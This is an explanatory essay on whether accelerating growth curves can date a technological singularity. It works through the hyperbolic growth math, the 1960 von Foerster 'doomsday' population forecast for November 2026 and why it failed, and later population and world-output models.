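# Whether curves of accelerating progress concentrate transformative change near a singularity

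## What it means to date a singularity from a growth curve

The technological singularity is a hypothetical stage in history at which technology advances so fast that life afterwards bears little resemblance to life before. The idea dates from the 1950s, and it gave rise to a tradition of forecasting from growth curves. A forecaster takes a long record of something that has grown faster and faster, such as world population or world economic output, fits an equation to it, and calculates the date at which the equation would give an infinite value. These forecasters expect much of the largest change in human history to happen in the years or decades just before that date. Such change would be transformative, meaning that it would alter the economy or human capabilities at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

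### Three meanings of "singularity"

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine ways writers use the word "singularity". Three matter most for dates: a mathematical infinity, a limit to prediction, and machine intelligence feeding back on itself.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, often because its value becomes infinite. A literal technological singularity would be a date at which progress becomes infinitely fast, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who think this plausible. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that for a singularity to occur, machine intelligence would have to outpace exponential growth, which has a constant percentage rate, and its doubling time would have to shrink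 to zero. Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect this, and added that virtually nothing in nature or society grows superexponentially, meaning at a rising percentage rate. That last claim was too hasty. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied under the post that the human population once grew by 0.001 percent a year, later by 0.01 percent, then 0.1 and then 1.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected technology to produce minds more intelligent than ours, and thought that people could no more foresee what follows than animals could foresee human history. He still gave a date range, saying he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He based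 it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and his argument does not require any quantity to become infinite. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the idea, also described a limit to prediction in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006). He compared it to the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are finite but an outside observer can hardly see any further.

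The feedback meaning goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a still better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He proposed a cause but did not specify the shape of the curve. He thought such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, but this was a separate judgement that did not follow from his argument.

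Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), separated a modest version of the belief in accelerating change from a strong one. In the modest version, technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty will underestimate how much will change. In the strong version, change follows curves smooth enough to predict "with fair precision" when particular technologies will arrive. Dating a singularity combines the strong version with the mathematical meaning of the word. It assumes that progress follows a curve regular enough to date the largest changes, and that these changes cluster shortly before the curve becomes infinite. Either assumption can fail without the other. For example, progress could follow a perfectly regular curve without the largest changes clustering at all.

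Yudkowsky also noticed that the strong versions of the three ideas conflict. Extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts Vinge, who held that we can't predict what happens after that arrival. It also contradicts Good, because it assumes that machines much faster than people would improve chips at the old human pace. Any date based on a fitted curve has the same problem, because the curve describes growth under past conditions and the predicted event would change those conditions.

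### The hyperbolic equation and its date

The equation for exponential growth is dx/dt = a·x, where x is the size of the growing thing and a is its growth rate. Every doubling takes the same time. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, relates an observation about this equation by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who in 1960 fitted a faster curve to world population and arrived at a date in November 2026. If two populations each grow by 1 percent a year, then together they also grow by 1 percent a year. Exponential growth thus requires no dealings between them. But people copy one another's inventions, and a larger population has more inventors to copy from, so one might expect its percentage growth rate to be higher. The simplest equation with this property is

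dx/dt = a·x^(1+B)

Here a is a positive constant and B is the feedback exponent, which measures how strongly size speeds up growth. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^B. A 1 percent increase in x raises this rate by about B percent of its current value. Growth is exponential if B = 0, because the rate then doesn't depend on x, and hyperbolic if B is above 0.

To solve the equation, collect the terms in x on one side, x^−(1+B) dx = a dt, and integrate from a starting size x₀ at time 0:

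x₀^−B − x^−B = a·B·t

and therefore

x = (x₀^−B − a·B·t)^(−1/B)

The expression in brackets shrinks by the same amount every year. It reaches zero at the time T = x₀^−B/(a·B), and there x becomes infinite. T is the singular date, and T − t is the remaining time. In terms of remaining time the solution is shorter:

x = [a·B·(T − t)]^(−1/B)

Substituting this into the growth rate a·x^B cancels the constant a, and what remains is

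growth rate = 1/(B × remaining time)

With B = 1, a hundred years before its singular date, x grows at 1 percent a year. It grows at 2 percent with fifty years left and 10 percent with ten years left. Each halving of the remaining time multiplies x by 2^(1/B), which is 1/B doublings, so x doubles once if B is 1 and twice if B is 0.5.

A hyperbolic curve becomes a straight line on a chart of the logarithm of size against the logarithm of the time left before the singularity. Roodman plots world economic output this way, using the years left until 2050. The line through his data keeps rising but never reaches 2050, because that would be zero years left and a logarithmic axis has no zero.

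Solving the growth-rate formula for time gives the singular date. If something grows at 2 percent a year and the exponent B is 1, the date lies 50 years ahead. With B = 0.5 it lies 100 years ahead, and with B = 0.1 it lies 500 years ahead. Johansen and Sornette (2013), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that any positive exponent, however small, produces an infinity in finite time. Knowing only that a singular date exists is therefore almost useless to a planner, because the exponent determines whether the date falls within his children's lifetimes or in the remote future.

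A forecaster can also use the formula to test whether growth is hyperbolic, by recalculating T every year from the latest growth rate while keeping B the same. If growth is hyperbolic, T stays the same. If growth has settled at a constant 2 percent, T moves one year later each year, and if growth is slowing, T moves later by more than a year each year.

### Ten doublings

If B = 1 and x equals 1 at 1,024 years before the singular date T, the first five doublings last 512, 256, 128, 64 and 32 years, for a total of 992 years. The next five last 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, for a total of 31 years, and end one year before T with x at 1,024. Half of the ten doublings therefore fall in the last 3 percent of the period.

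An exponential curve with the same ten doublings over the same 1,023 years takes about 102 years for each, so its last 31 years contain about 0.3 of a doubling.

A different exponent changes the number of doublings but not how they are distributed over time. With B = 0.5 there are twenty doublings, and ten of them fall in the last 31 years. The halfway point depends on where one starts and stops counting. Half the doublings have occurred when the time left before the singularity equals the geometric mean of the times left at the start and the end, which here is the square root of 1,024 × 1, or 32 years.

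The stopping point is questionable because the curve cannot hold all the way to T. If growth in the example had left the curve 32 years before T, the last five doublings would not have happened. Half of the other five would have fallen in the roughly 150 years before growth left the curve, which is still a concentration but spread over several lifetimes. The dramatic part of the claim therefore depends on the last stretch of the curve, where the forecaster has no data and the equation is most likely to fail.

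People who work with such models know this and still defend them. Sandberg argues that a simplified model need not hold for all time, and that one with an infinity in it may describe current and near-future growth accurately before it stops applying. He criticises economists who choose their equations to rule out explosive growth in advance. Johansen and Sornette describe singularities as idealisations that do not occur in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Both defences are reasonable, but both make the date less informative. If T is only the time by which the model must have failed, the failure comes earlier by an unknown margin and may be a slowdown.

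### What counts as change

The growth in the example can also be counted in absolute units instead of doublings. Over the ten doublings, x rises by 1,023 units, and 992 of these, or 97 percent, arrive in the last 31 years. But counting units makes even ordinary compound growth look concentrated, since the exponential makes 19 percent of its gain in the last 3 percent of the time.

People planning their lives do not care about units or doublings in themselves, and either can be only loosely related to human experience. Kevin Kenny, a commenter on the CITP post, gave the example of bookkeeping. A clerk took perhaps a minute over a ledger entry, an adding machine cut that to a couple of seconds, and a punched-card tabulator made about a hundred entries a second. Each step changed offices a great deal, but nobody would notice another hundred operations a second on a machine that already performs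 billions. The example is a reason to count doublings rather than units, but it does not show that every doubling matters equally.

Total output can double without making anyone richer. Sandberg describes a well-known model by the economist Michael Kremer in which population and technology drive each other towards a singular date while output per person stays at subsistence level. In that model, total output could double ten times, five of them within a generation, and there would be about a thousand times as many people, each as poor as their ancestors.

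The infinity may come from the choice of measure. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of mean time between failures, an engineering measure of reliability. Suppose that a machine's failure rate falls by the same amount every year and will reach zero in 2040. The mean time between failures is one divided by the failure rate, so it follows a hyperbola with B = 1 and a singular date of 2040. On that date the machine stops making mistakes at its particular task, which would be useful but hardly a turning point in history. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for a singularity that disappears when one measures the same process on another scale.

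### Other shapes of growth

Hyperbolic growth is one of several curves that accelerate. The logistic curve, the S-shape that biologists use for a population in a limited habitat, follows dx/dt = a·x·(1 − x/K), where K is a ceiling. It starts out almost exactly exponential, gains most per year at its inflection point, when x is half of K, and then levels off. A double exponential, whose logarithm grows exponentially, follows dx/dt = a·x·log x. It grows faster than exponentially but is finite at every date. Ord also discusses dx/dt = e^x, in which growth rises even faster with size than in the hyperbolic equation.

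The table shows each curve over the same 1,023 years. Curves with a singular date stop one year before it. The exponential, the logistic and the hyperbola grow from a size of 1 to 1,024, and the logistic ends at its inflection point. The double exponential grows from 2 to 2,048, because its equation gives no growth from a size of 1. The last curve also starts at 1, and a constant *a* sets its time scale.

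| Curve | Equation | Singular date | Doublings in 1,023 years | Doublings in last 31 years | Share of absolute gain in last 31 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | dx/dt = a·x·(1 − x/K) | none | 10 | 0.2 | 12% |
| Exponential | dx/dt = a·x | none | 10 | 0.3 | 19% |
| Double exponential | dx/dt = a·x·log x | none | 10 | 0.8 | 41% |
| Hyperbolic, B = 1 | dx/dt = a·x² | yes | 10 | 5 | 97% |
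| Exponential feedback | dx/dt = a·e^x | yes | 3 | 0.8 | 50% |

The curve in the last row has a singular date, but one year before that date x has climbed only from 1 to about 8. It doesn't reach 1,024 until about 10^−441 of a year remains, which is far too short for anything to happen. As Ord puts it, such a curve lags behind every hyperbola until the last moment. Proving that a model has a singular date therefore doesn't prove that the decades before it are eventful.

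The curves in the last two rows can describe the same process on two scales, because the solution of dx/dt = a·e^x is, up to a constant, the logarithm of a hyperbola with B = 1. Ord illustrates such a choice of scale with chess. A player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of their playing strength, measured by the odds of winning. Chess programs that improve steadily in Elo therefore improve exponentially in strength, and both descriptions are correct. Taking logarithms preserves a singular date where there is one, since the logarithm of something that grows without limit also grows without limit, but it changes the number of doublings in the last 31 years.

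Double exponentials are a plausible alternative to hyperbolas. Roodman notes that the economist Ronald Lee built a model in which population and technology affect each other, much like the feedback others cite for hyperbolic growth, but its solutions are double exponentials that never reach a singularity. Ord found that Kurzweil thought dx/dt = a·x·log x more plausible than the hyperbolic form, because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. Kurzweil's well-known dates therefore mark when computing power crosses thresholds he chose. Such dates can be calculated from a curve that never becomes infinite, but they are only meaningful if there are good grounds for the threshold.

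Logistic growth also concentrates change around a date in the middle, with 80 percent of the rise taking place within about six times the early doubling time. Some writers have used "singularity" for this inflection point, where change is fastest before it slows. Yudkowsky objected that this is only a definition and that nothing follows from it. But it would matter a good deal to someone making plans whether they lived at the steepest part of such a curve or a century before or after it.

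### Why an exponential has no knee

Popular accounts often place the present at the "knee" of an exponential curve, where a long flat stretch turns sharply upwards. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) quotes Kurzweil on growth that becomes explosive "beyond the knee of the curve" and replies that exponential curves have no knees. Moving ten doublings along such a curve multiplies every value by 1,024, so rescaling the vertical axis by that factor gives an identical picture.

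The apparent knee is a product of the chart. On a linear scale, a curve seems to lift off the bottom when it reaches perhaps a tenth of the height of the page. An exponential reaches that height 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge, wherever the edge is. For something that doubles every two years, a chart ending in 1990 has its knee in 1983, and one ending in 2020 has it in 2013. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, makes the same point by plotting an exponential on a logarithmic scale, where it is a straight line.

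Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, then tries to give the word "knee" a usable meaning. He defines the knee as the moment when growth that still looks exponential begins to affect society seriously, and from three cases (American oil production, transistor counts and world population) he places it at 7 to 13 percent of the eventual ceiling. At most a fourteenfold increase would then remain, too little for a singularity. But Modis assumes what he should show, because his argument needs a known ceiling. For transistors, he imposed one by requiring his curve to level off by the late 2020s. If the ceiling is very high, a technology may well disrupt lives when it has reached only a thousandth of it.

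In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium, Kevin Kelly argued that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer, because an exponential looks about to shoot up from whatever year one views it. This is true of exponentials, but a hyperbola is steepest near a fixed date. If world population had followed a hyperbola with B = 1 and a singular date of 2050, a statistician in 1800 could have measured annual growth of 0.4 percent and calculated that 250 years remained. A statistician in 2000 would have measured 2 percent and calculated that 50 years remained, which gives the same date. Kelly's objection rules out singularities read off exponential charts, but it doesn't settle whether any real series is hyperbolic.

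### Why early data rarely settle the shape

That question is hard to answer from the early part of a curve. If an exponential starts 1,024 years before T with the same size and growth rate as the hyperbola of the ten doublings, the hyperbola is only half of one percent ahead after a century. No estimate of an ancient population or economy is nearly that accurate. The curves become easy to tell apart only after a large fraction of the time before T has passed, and by then much of the warning the date could have given is lost.

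The early part of a logistic curve is also hard to distinguish from an exponential. Modis calculates that an exponential matched to the start of an S-curve is only 11 percent above it when the S-curve reaches 10 percent of its ceiling, 15 percent above it at 13 percent of the ceiling, and twice as high at half the ceiling. Annual figures for cumulative oil production in the United States from 1859 to 1951 fit an exponential about as well as an S-curve, and the two visibly diverged only after that. Forecasters who prefer S-curves gain no advantage from this, because early data are as poor a guide to the height of a ceiling as to the date of a singularity.

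Even if growth is hyperbolic, the singularity date T is hard to determine, because a different exponent can compensate for a later T. When Johansen and Sornette tried to fit historical series directly, they got many solutions whose typical errors differed by a few percent at most. They then fixed T in advance and looked for a straight line on logarithmic axes. For world population, 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the acceleration, though later dates matched recent centuries better and early centuries worse. When they let T vary in the fit, the best fit gave 2078.

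Kurzweil's own illustration shows that a few intervals can't establish whether a growth curve reaches a singularity. As Michael Bess restates it in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to a book on the future of technology, all the technological progress of the twentieth century would take 20 years at the pace of the year 2000. Because the pace keeps rising, the next equal amount of progress takes only 14 years, and the one after that takes 7. Bess objects that this soon becomes absurd if taken literally, but whether it does depends on the later intervals. If they keep halving, to 3.5 years and then 1.75, they add up to 28 years, and infinitely many centuries' worth of progress occurs by 2028. But 14 and 7 also fit a pace that merely doubles about every ten years. The next intervals are then roughly 4.7 and 3.5 years, and the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity to date, even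 though the third interval is only about fourteen months longer than under halving.

A rising growth rate does not by itself imply a singularity, as another of Ord's examples shows. If a measure x grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after, and its growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, then x grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. By contrast, a hyperbola whose growth rate doubled from 10 to 20 percent in one month would become infinite a month later. Ord shows more generally that a finite stretch of data can neither confirm nor exclude a singular date unless one assumes the form of the equation, because whether x reaches infinity depends on how growth responds to values of x that nobody has yet observed. For example, changing dx/dt = a·x·log x to dx/dt = a·x·(log x)² is enough to create a singular date.

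## World population and the forecast for November 2026

The best-known singular date is 13 November 2026. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science*, forecast that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. The date was 66 years after the forecast, so this is one of the few forecasts of its kind that anyone can check from beginning to end.

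### How the authors obtained the date

Biologists usually assume that crowding lowers births or raises deaths, which gives a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that this need not hold for a species that can communicate. They drew on game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. In their account, animals that can't communicate play against one another, and one animal's gain is mostly another's loss. People can form coalitions, until humanity acts as a single player whose only opponent is nature. A larger coalition may be better at overcoming famine and disease. If so, productivity, their term for the birth rate minus the death rate, rises with population.

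They wrote productivity as a constant times a power of the population, which gives the hyperbolic equation with x as the number of people. They then searched the literature for estimates of world population, threw out those that seemed to copy another, and kept 24, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The best-fitting curve was

population = 179 billion / (remaining time in years)^0.99

with a singular date of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The power 0.99 is 1/B, so the feedback exponent B was about 1.01, and the growth rate rose almost exactly in proportion to population. The estimates typically lay about 7 percent from the curve.

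The decimals in 2026.87 narrow the date to the days from 12 to 16 November. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, which fell on a Friday in 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) that the choice of day was a joke, in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, a Newsweek article published that day. Even the forecast's margin of 5.5 years was too narrow. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the model, gets a reasonable fit with a date near 2100 by lowering B to about 0.85.

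"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" expresses much more confidence. It calculates that Charlemagne, using the population figures he could have had, would have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. A forecast made in 1960 had to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond the last data point, so the paper expects its own date to be right to within about ten years. But the 4 percent is a share of the years since Christ's birth. On the paper's curve, population had doubled about five times in those nineteen centuries and would have to double infinitely many times in the next 66 years.

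### The proposal to control population

The paper's most quoted line is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but will be "squeezed to death". It was a reply both to optimists of the time, who thought technology would feed any number of people, and to pessimists, who thought resources would run out. Von Foerster and colleagues agreed with the optimists about food, because population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions. They concluded that people would have to stop the growth themselves and should not wait for hunger to stop it.

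They proposed a "peoplo-stat" for this, a mechanism that would work like a thermostat and hold population constant. The level mattered less to them than keeping it constant. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, the mechanism would have to act on births, halving the birth rate to a little over two children per family. The paper lists legislation, the loss of tax deductions and heavy taxes on families with more than two children as others' suggestions. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster, a father of three, did not really believe in the infinity and used it to get attention.

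It is hard to tell from the paper whether von Foerster had coercion in mind. The historian Alan MacEachern reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that he searched von Foerster's archive and found nothing to suggest it. He found a letter from a woman in Nova Scotia who described unwanted pregnancies among women she knew and wanted the law changed so that women could decide for themselves. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026), who had discussed the original paper with von Foerster, says he thinks its larger point was that past data cannot predict systems that adapt and regulate themselves. That reading fits the paper's call for control, but not the calculation about Charlemagne, which von Foerster and his coauthors offered as evidence that the date was reliable.

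### Objections in the 1960s

*Science* printed letters from mathematicians and demographers who called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports critics' objection that the model ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply.

A rough calculation shows how strong this objection is. If a quarter of all people were women of childbearing age, each had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by 25 percent a year, far faster than is possible in practice. The formula passes that rate at the end of 2022, so it had to fail at least four years before November 2026. By the end of 2022, however, it predicts about 45 billion people. The objection therefore ruled out an infinite population but not a catastrophe almost as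 bad, and it gave no reason to expect that growth would slow decades earlier.

The authors stood by both the mathematics and the conclusion. Their replies carried all three names, but MacEachern found that von Foerster alone wrote them, and that he had written a withering answer to one letter before learning, at the last moment, that the letter was a joke. The website of Stuart Umpleby, a scholar of cybernetics, has a list of the debate that includes their 1962 paper *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. In the usual sense of these words, a projection is what follows if a trend continues, and a forecast is a claim that it will continue. The 1960 paper has an "if" in its subtitle and can be read as a projection, in which case it was never wrong but gave nobody a reason to expect anything in 2026.

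### The formula and the actual counts

The table compares the formula with estimates of world population. The estimates up to 1975 come from Vox's *We've worried about overpopulation for centuries. And we've always been wrong*, and those for 1990 and 2020 are rounded United Nations figures.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate or count (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.19 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
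| 1800 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| 1928 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The first row casts doubt on the close fit reported in 1960. The estimates used then typically deviated from the curve by only 7 percent, so those for the earliest centuries must have been close to it. But the more recent estimate for the time of Christ is twice the formula's value. The curve matched what scholars of the 1950s believed about ancient populations, and those beliefs were uncertain.

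The formula predicted population well for a long time after publication. The economist Javier Birchenall found that it beat conventional demographic projections in the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. His retrospective in *Science* is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). In 1987, Umpleby published an article titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

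Writers disagree about when the data left the curve. SciTechDaily gives about 1993, halfway to the forecast date. In the abstract of the talk *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms says that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. The blog post with the interactive model puts the departure around 2000, and others say 1960. Separating the number of people from the growth rate resolves most of the disagreement. The formula's growth rate was 1.5 percent in 1960, 2.7 percent by 1990 and 14 percent by 2020. The real growth rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and then fell. Population therefore ran ahead of the formula at first and was 11 percent ahead by 1975. It did not lose that lead until the mid-1990s, so the total alone appeared to confirm the forecast for a quarter of a century after the growth rate began to fall.

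Recalculating the singular date from the latest growth rate would have revealed the problem sooner. In 1965, when growth was 2 percent, a statistician would have found about 50 years remaining, which gives a date around 2015. In 1990, when growth was about 1.7 percent, the same calculation gave 2048, although the population was still within about 5 percent of the formula's value. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) fits a curve to the United Nations projections, with growth of 0.88 percent in 2025 and 0.49 percent in 2050. These rates give singular dates of 2137 and 2252.

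### The demographic transition

Population growth slowed because of the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, and the population grows until birth rates follow. Marois and Lutz (2026), in *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy*, date the start of the transition to nineteenth-century France and describe it as well advanced everywhere, though less so in sub-Saharan Africa.

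A country with 40 births and 38 deaths a year per thousand people grows by 0.2 percent a year. If medicine and sanitation cut deaths to 15, growth rises to 2.5 percent. If births then drop to 17, growth returns to 0.2 percent. While deaths are falling, the growth rate keeps rising, and population growth can look hyperbolic. But deaths cannot fall below zero, so the growth rate can never exceed the birth rate, however many people there are to share ideas. The twentieth-century acceleration owed much to this one-time fall in deaths. A Hungarian news article, Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), notes that growth came from more children surviving, not from parents wanting more of them. Families then had fewer children, partly because of contraception and the move to cities.

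Vox attributes the fall in births mostly to women's education and access to contraception. In a logistic model, by contrast, crowding and scarcity slow growth. *End of the world in 2026?* says the formula failed because it has no resource limit, but families became smallest in wealthy countries.

By November 2026, public worry had shifted from population growth to declining births. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, reported a population of about 8.3 billion a month beforehand and noted that demographers in dozens of countries were worried about the decline. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the formula but unfair to the paper, which ended by urging smaller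 families. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, close to the cut the paper recommended, and SciTechDaily says the world followed that recommendation. There is little sign that the paper caused the decline, since birth rates had begun to fall in parts of Europe long before 1960.

### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Von Foerster's argument about coalitions was a loose explanation of why a larger population should grow faster. Michael Kremer gave a more exact one in 1993. In his model, output depends on labour, technology and a fixed amount of land. Population grows until it has used up the gain from any better technology, so output per person stays at subsistence level and population keeps pace with technology. Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention at no extra cost. Twice as many people therefore produce twice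 as many inventions, which makes technology's percentage growth rate proportional to population. Population's percentage growth rate is then also proportional to population, which is hyperbolic growth with B = 1.

Kremer compared this with estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1990, and growth rates rose roughly in proportion to population until the slowdown after 1960. But he had only about three dozen data points, and nobody counted the early populations. Scholars estimated the oldest figures largely by multiplying the land people could have lived on by a plausible density of hunter-gatherers, which produces smooth guesses that tend to fit a smooth curve.

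He also had a test that did not depend on the shape of a curve. When the ice melted at the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut human populations off from one another. If larger populations have more ideas, then among regions that started with similar technology, those with more land, and so more people, should have advanced further by 1500, shortly after Europeans reached the Americas. Africa, Asia and Europe together had about five people per square kilometre by then and the most advanced technology. The Americas had cities and farming but fewer than 0.4 people per square kilometre. Australia had about 0.03 and no agriculture, and the Tasmanians lacked several tools that Australians had. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, a small island north of Tasmania, died out a few thousand years after the separation.

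The order matches Kremer's prediction, but there are only five cases, and the density estimates for Tasmania overlap with those for Australia. The regions also differed in more than size. Eurasia had many more plants and animals suitable for farming, which could have produced dense populations and advanced technology even if the number of inventors made no difference. The comparison somewhat supports the idea that larger connected populations innovate more, but it can't establish that B is 1 rather than, say, 0.5.

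Kremer accounted for the demographic transition in a fuller version of the model, where population growth rises with income while people are poor and falls once they become rich. The feedback loop therefore ends without a food shortage.

### Why the loop broke

The blogger Scott Alexander developed this point in a 2019 essay that grew out of conversations with Paul Christiano. In his account, for most of history wealth turned into food, food into people, and people into new ideas that made more wealth. Around 1960 wealth stopped turning into people, because couples who could afford more children chose to have fewer. Machines replaced some of the missing workers, but a tractor that does the work of many farmhands cannot invent anything, so production kept growing without adding inventors as it had before. Alexander argued that this is why economic growth stopped accelerating around when population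 growth did.

Rich countries also got more researchers by sending a larger share of people into research. Alexander acknowledged this but thought discoveries had become harder to make as people used up the easy ones. His explanation therefore holds only if the extra researchers roughly offset the added difficulty, and he did not measure either.

One reader objected to Alexander's main chart, which plots the economy's doubling time against the number of years before 2020, on logarithmic axes. Measuring from 2020 spreads out the most recent points and makes the break after 1960 look sharper. Measured from 2050 or 2100, the points bunch together and a straight line fits them fairly well. Alexander replied with a chart by Christiano that uses the size of the economy instead of the date and needs no reference year. It shows the same pattern, so the break does not depend entirely on how Alexander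 drew the axis.

Alexander thought AI might restore the missing link, since money would buy computers, and the computers would do research that produces more money. The loop would no longer depend on nine months of pregnancy, twenty years of upbringing, or how many children couples want. But this would be a new loop, and population history doesn't show how strongly research by machines would lead to more machines, so it can't be used to estimate the exponent or the date.

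### A new fit with data to 2023

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the population curve with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Until about 3000 BCE, population grew almost exponentially, by only about 0.04 percent a year. Growth then sped up gradually. He finds that the much faster, nearly hyperbolic growth leading to a singular date in 2030 began only around 1700.

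He derives the earlier curve from a loop much like Kremer's. Write N for population and F for accumulated knowledge and technology, and suppose that N grows at a rate proportional to F, while F grows at a rate proportional to N:

dN/dt = c·F·N  and  dF/dt = k·N·F

where c and k are constants. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dF/dN = k/c, so F rises in a straight line with N. Putting that line back into the first equation gives

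dN/dt = N/T₀ + k·N²

where T₀ is a constant time. While N is small, the first term dominates and growth is exponential. When N is large, the second takes over and growth becomes hyperbolic with B = 1. A loop between people and ideas can therefore run for thousands of years without producing visible acceleration.

Yakovenko uses the same equation before and after 1700 but has to change its constants at that date, which roughly quadruples the speed at which population grows. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, citing a straight-line relation between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. This is weak evidence of the cause, because any two quantities that rise over the same centuries may show such a relation.

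For the years after 2000 he plots one divided by the population. A hyperbola with B = 1 then becomes a straight line that falls to zero at the singular date. The recent data bend away above the line, and Yakovenko describes them with a curve from physics that approaches zero, turns and goes back up:

1/N = √((T − t)² + 32²) / C

Here T is 2030, t is the year and C is a constant. Far from 2030, the 32 years have little effect and the curve is hyperbolic. At 2030, they keep the right-hand side above zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion instead of becoming infinite. It then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062.

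The peak follows from the choice of curve, because this equation always peaks at T and is symmetrical around it. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed a different correction, in which population levels off and never declines. Yakovenko rejects it because it puts the largest yearly increase at the singular date, while the actual increase peaked well before 2030. That is a good reason to reject Kapitza's curve, but it doesn't show that population will decline symmetrically.

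Recent figures already count against the forecast. World population reached 8.23 billion in 2025, five years earlier than forecast, according to the United Nations estimate that Zaccone and colleagues use, and the UN projects 9.66 billion in 2050. Yakovenko fitted slightly lower World Bank figures, but in his curve growth slows to about 0.5 percent in 2025, compared with 0.88 percent in Zaccone and colleagues' fit. To fall to 5.82 billion by 2062, world population would have to shrink by an average of 1.1 percent a year from 2030. Japan, whose decline is among the best known, is losing 0.77 percent of its population a year, according to Nautilus.

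### What earlier forecasters would have found

The 1960 paper's claim about Charlemagne and Napoleon implied that the predicted date had been stable for a thousand years, which later work contradicts. Birchenall calculated that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends since the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Yakovenko's curve for the period before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130, so someone who fitted it to perfect records in 1700 would have predicted a date eleven centuries later than someone who fitted the data from 1700 to 2000.

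The long record gave less protection against such errors than its length suggests. The 24 population estimates used in 1960 covered about a hundred generations but only about five doublings, the last of which took place while death rates were falling across much of the world. The world as a whole had never completed that decline, so the data could not show how many children parents would have once most children survived.

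## World output over ten thousand years

Population growth slowed after the 1960s, but the world economy kept growing because incomes rose while families shrank. Forecasters looking for long-run acceleration therefore turned to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) prefers output to population because he thinks it better reflects a society's capacity to innovate. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, to $74 trillion in 1990 dollars. Roodman supposes that the earliest doublings took millennia.

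### Estimating output without records

Economic historians estimate ancient output by multiplying population by income per person. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people and $400 each, which makes $1.6 billion. The $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, and nobody has measured what people consumed then. Maddison put average world income at $467 in year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. For the years in between, Roodman assumed that income moved in step with population. He acknowledges that this is probably wrong about the Black Death, because historians think European incomes rose after the plague, while his series shows average world income falling from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

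Between 10,000 BCE and year 1, income per person in the series rises by a sixth and population more than fortyfold. Output growth in that period therefore almost entirely reflects population growth, and a good fit to it adds almost nothing to what Kremer and von Foerster found. Income matters much more after 1500, with both income per person and population growing about seventeenfold by 2019.

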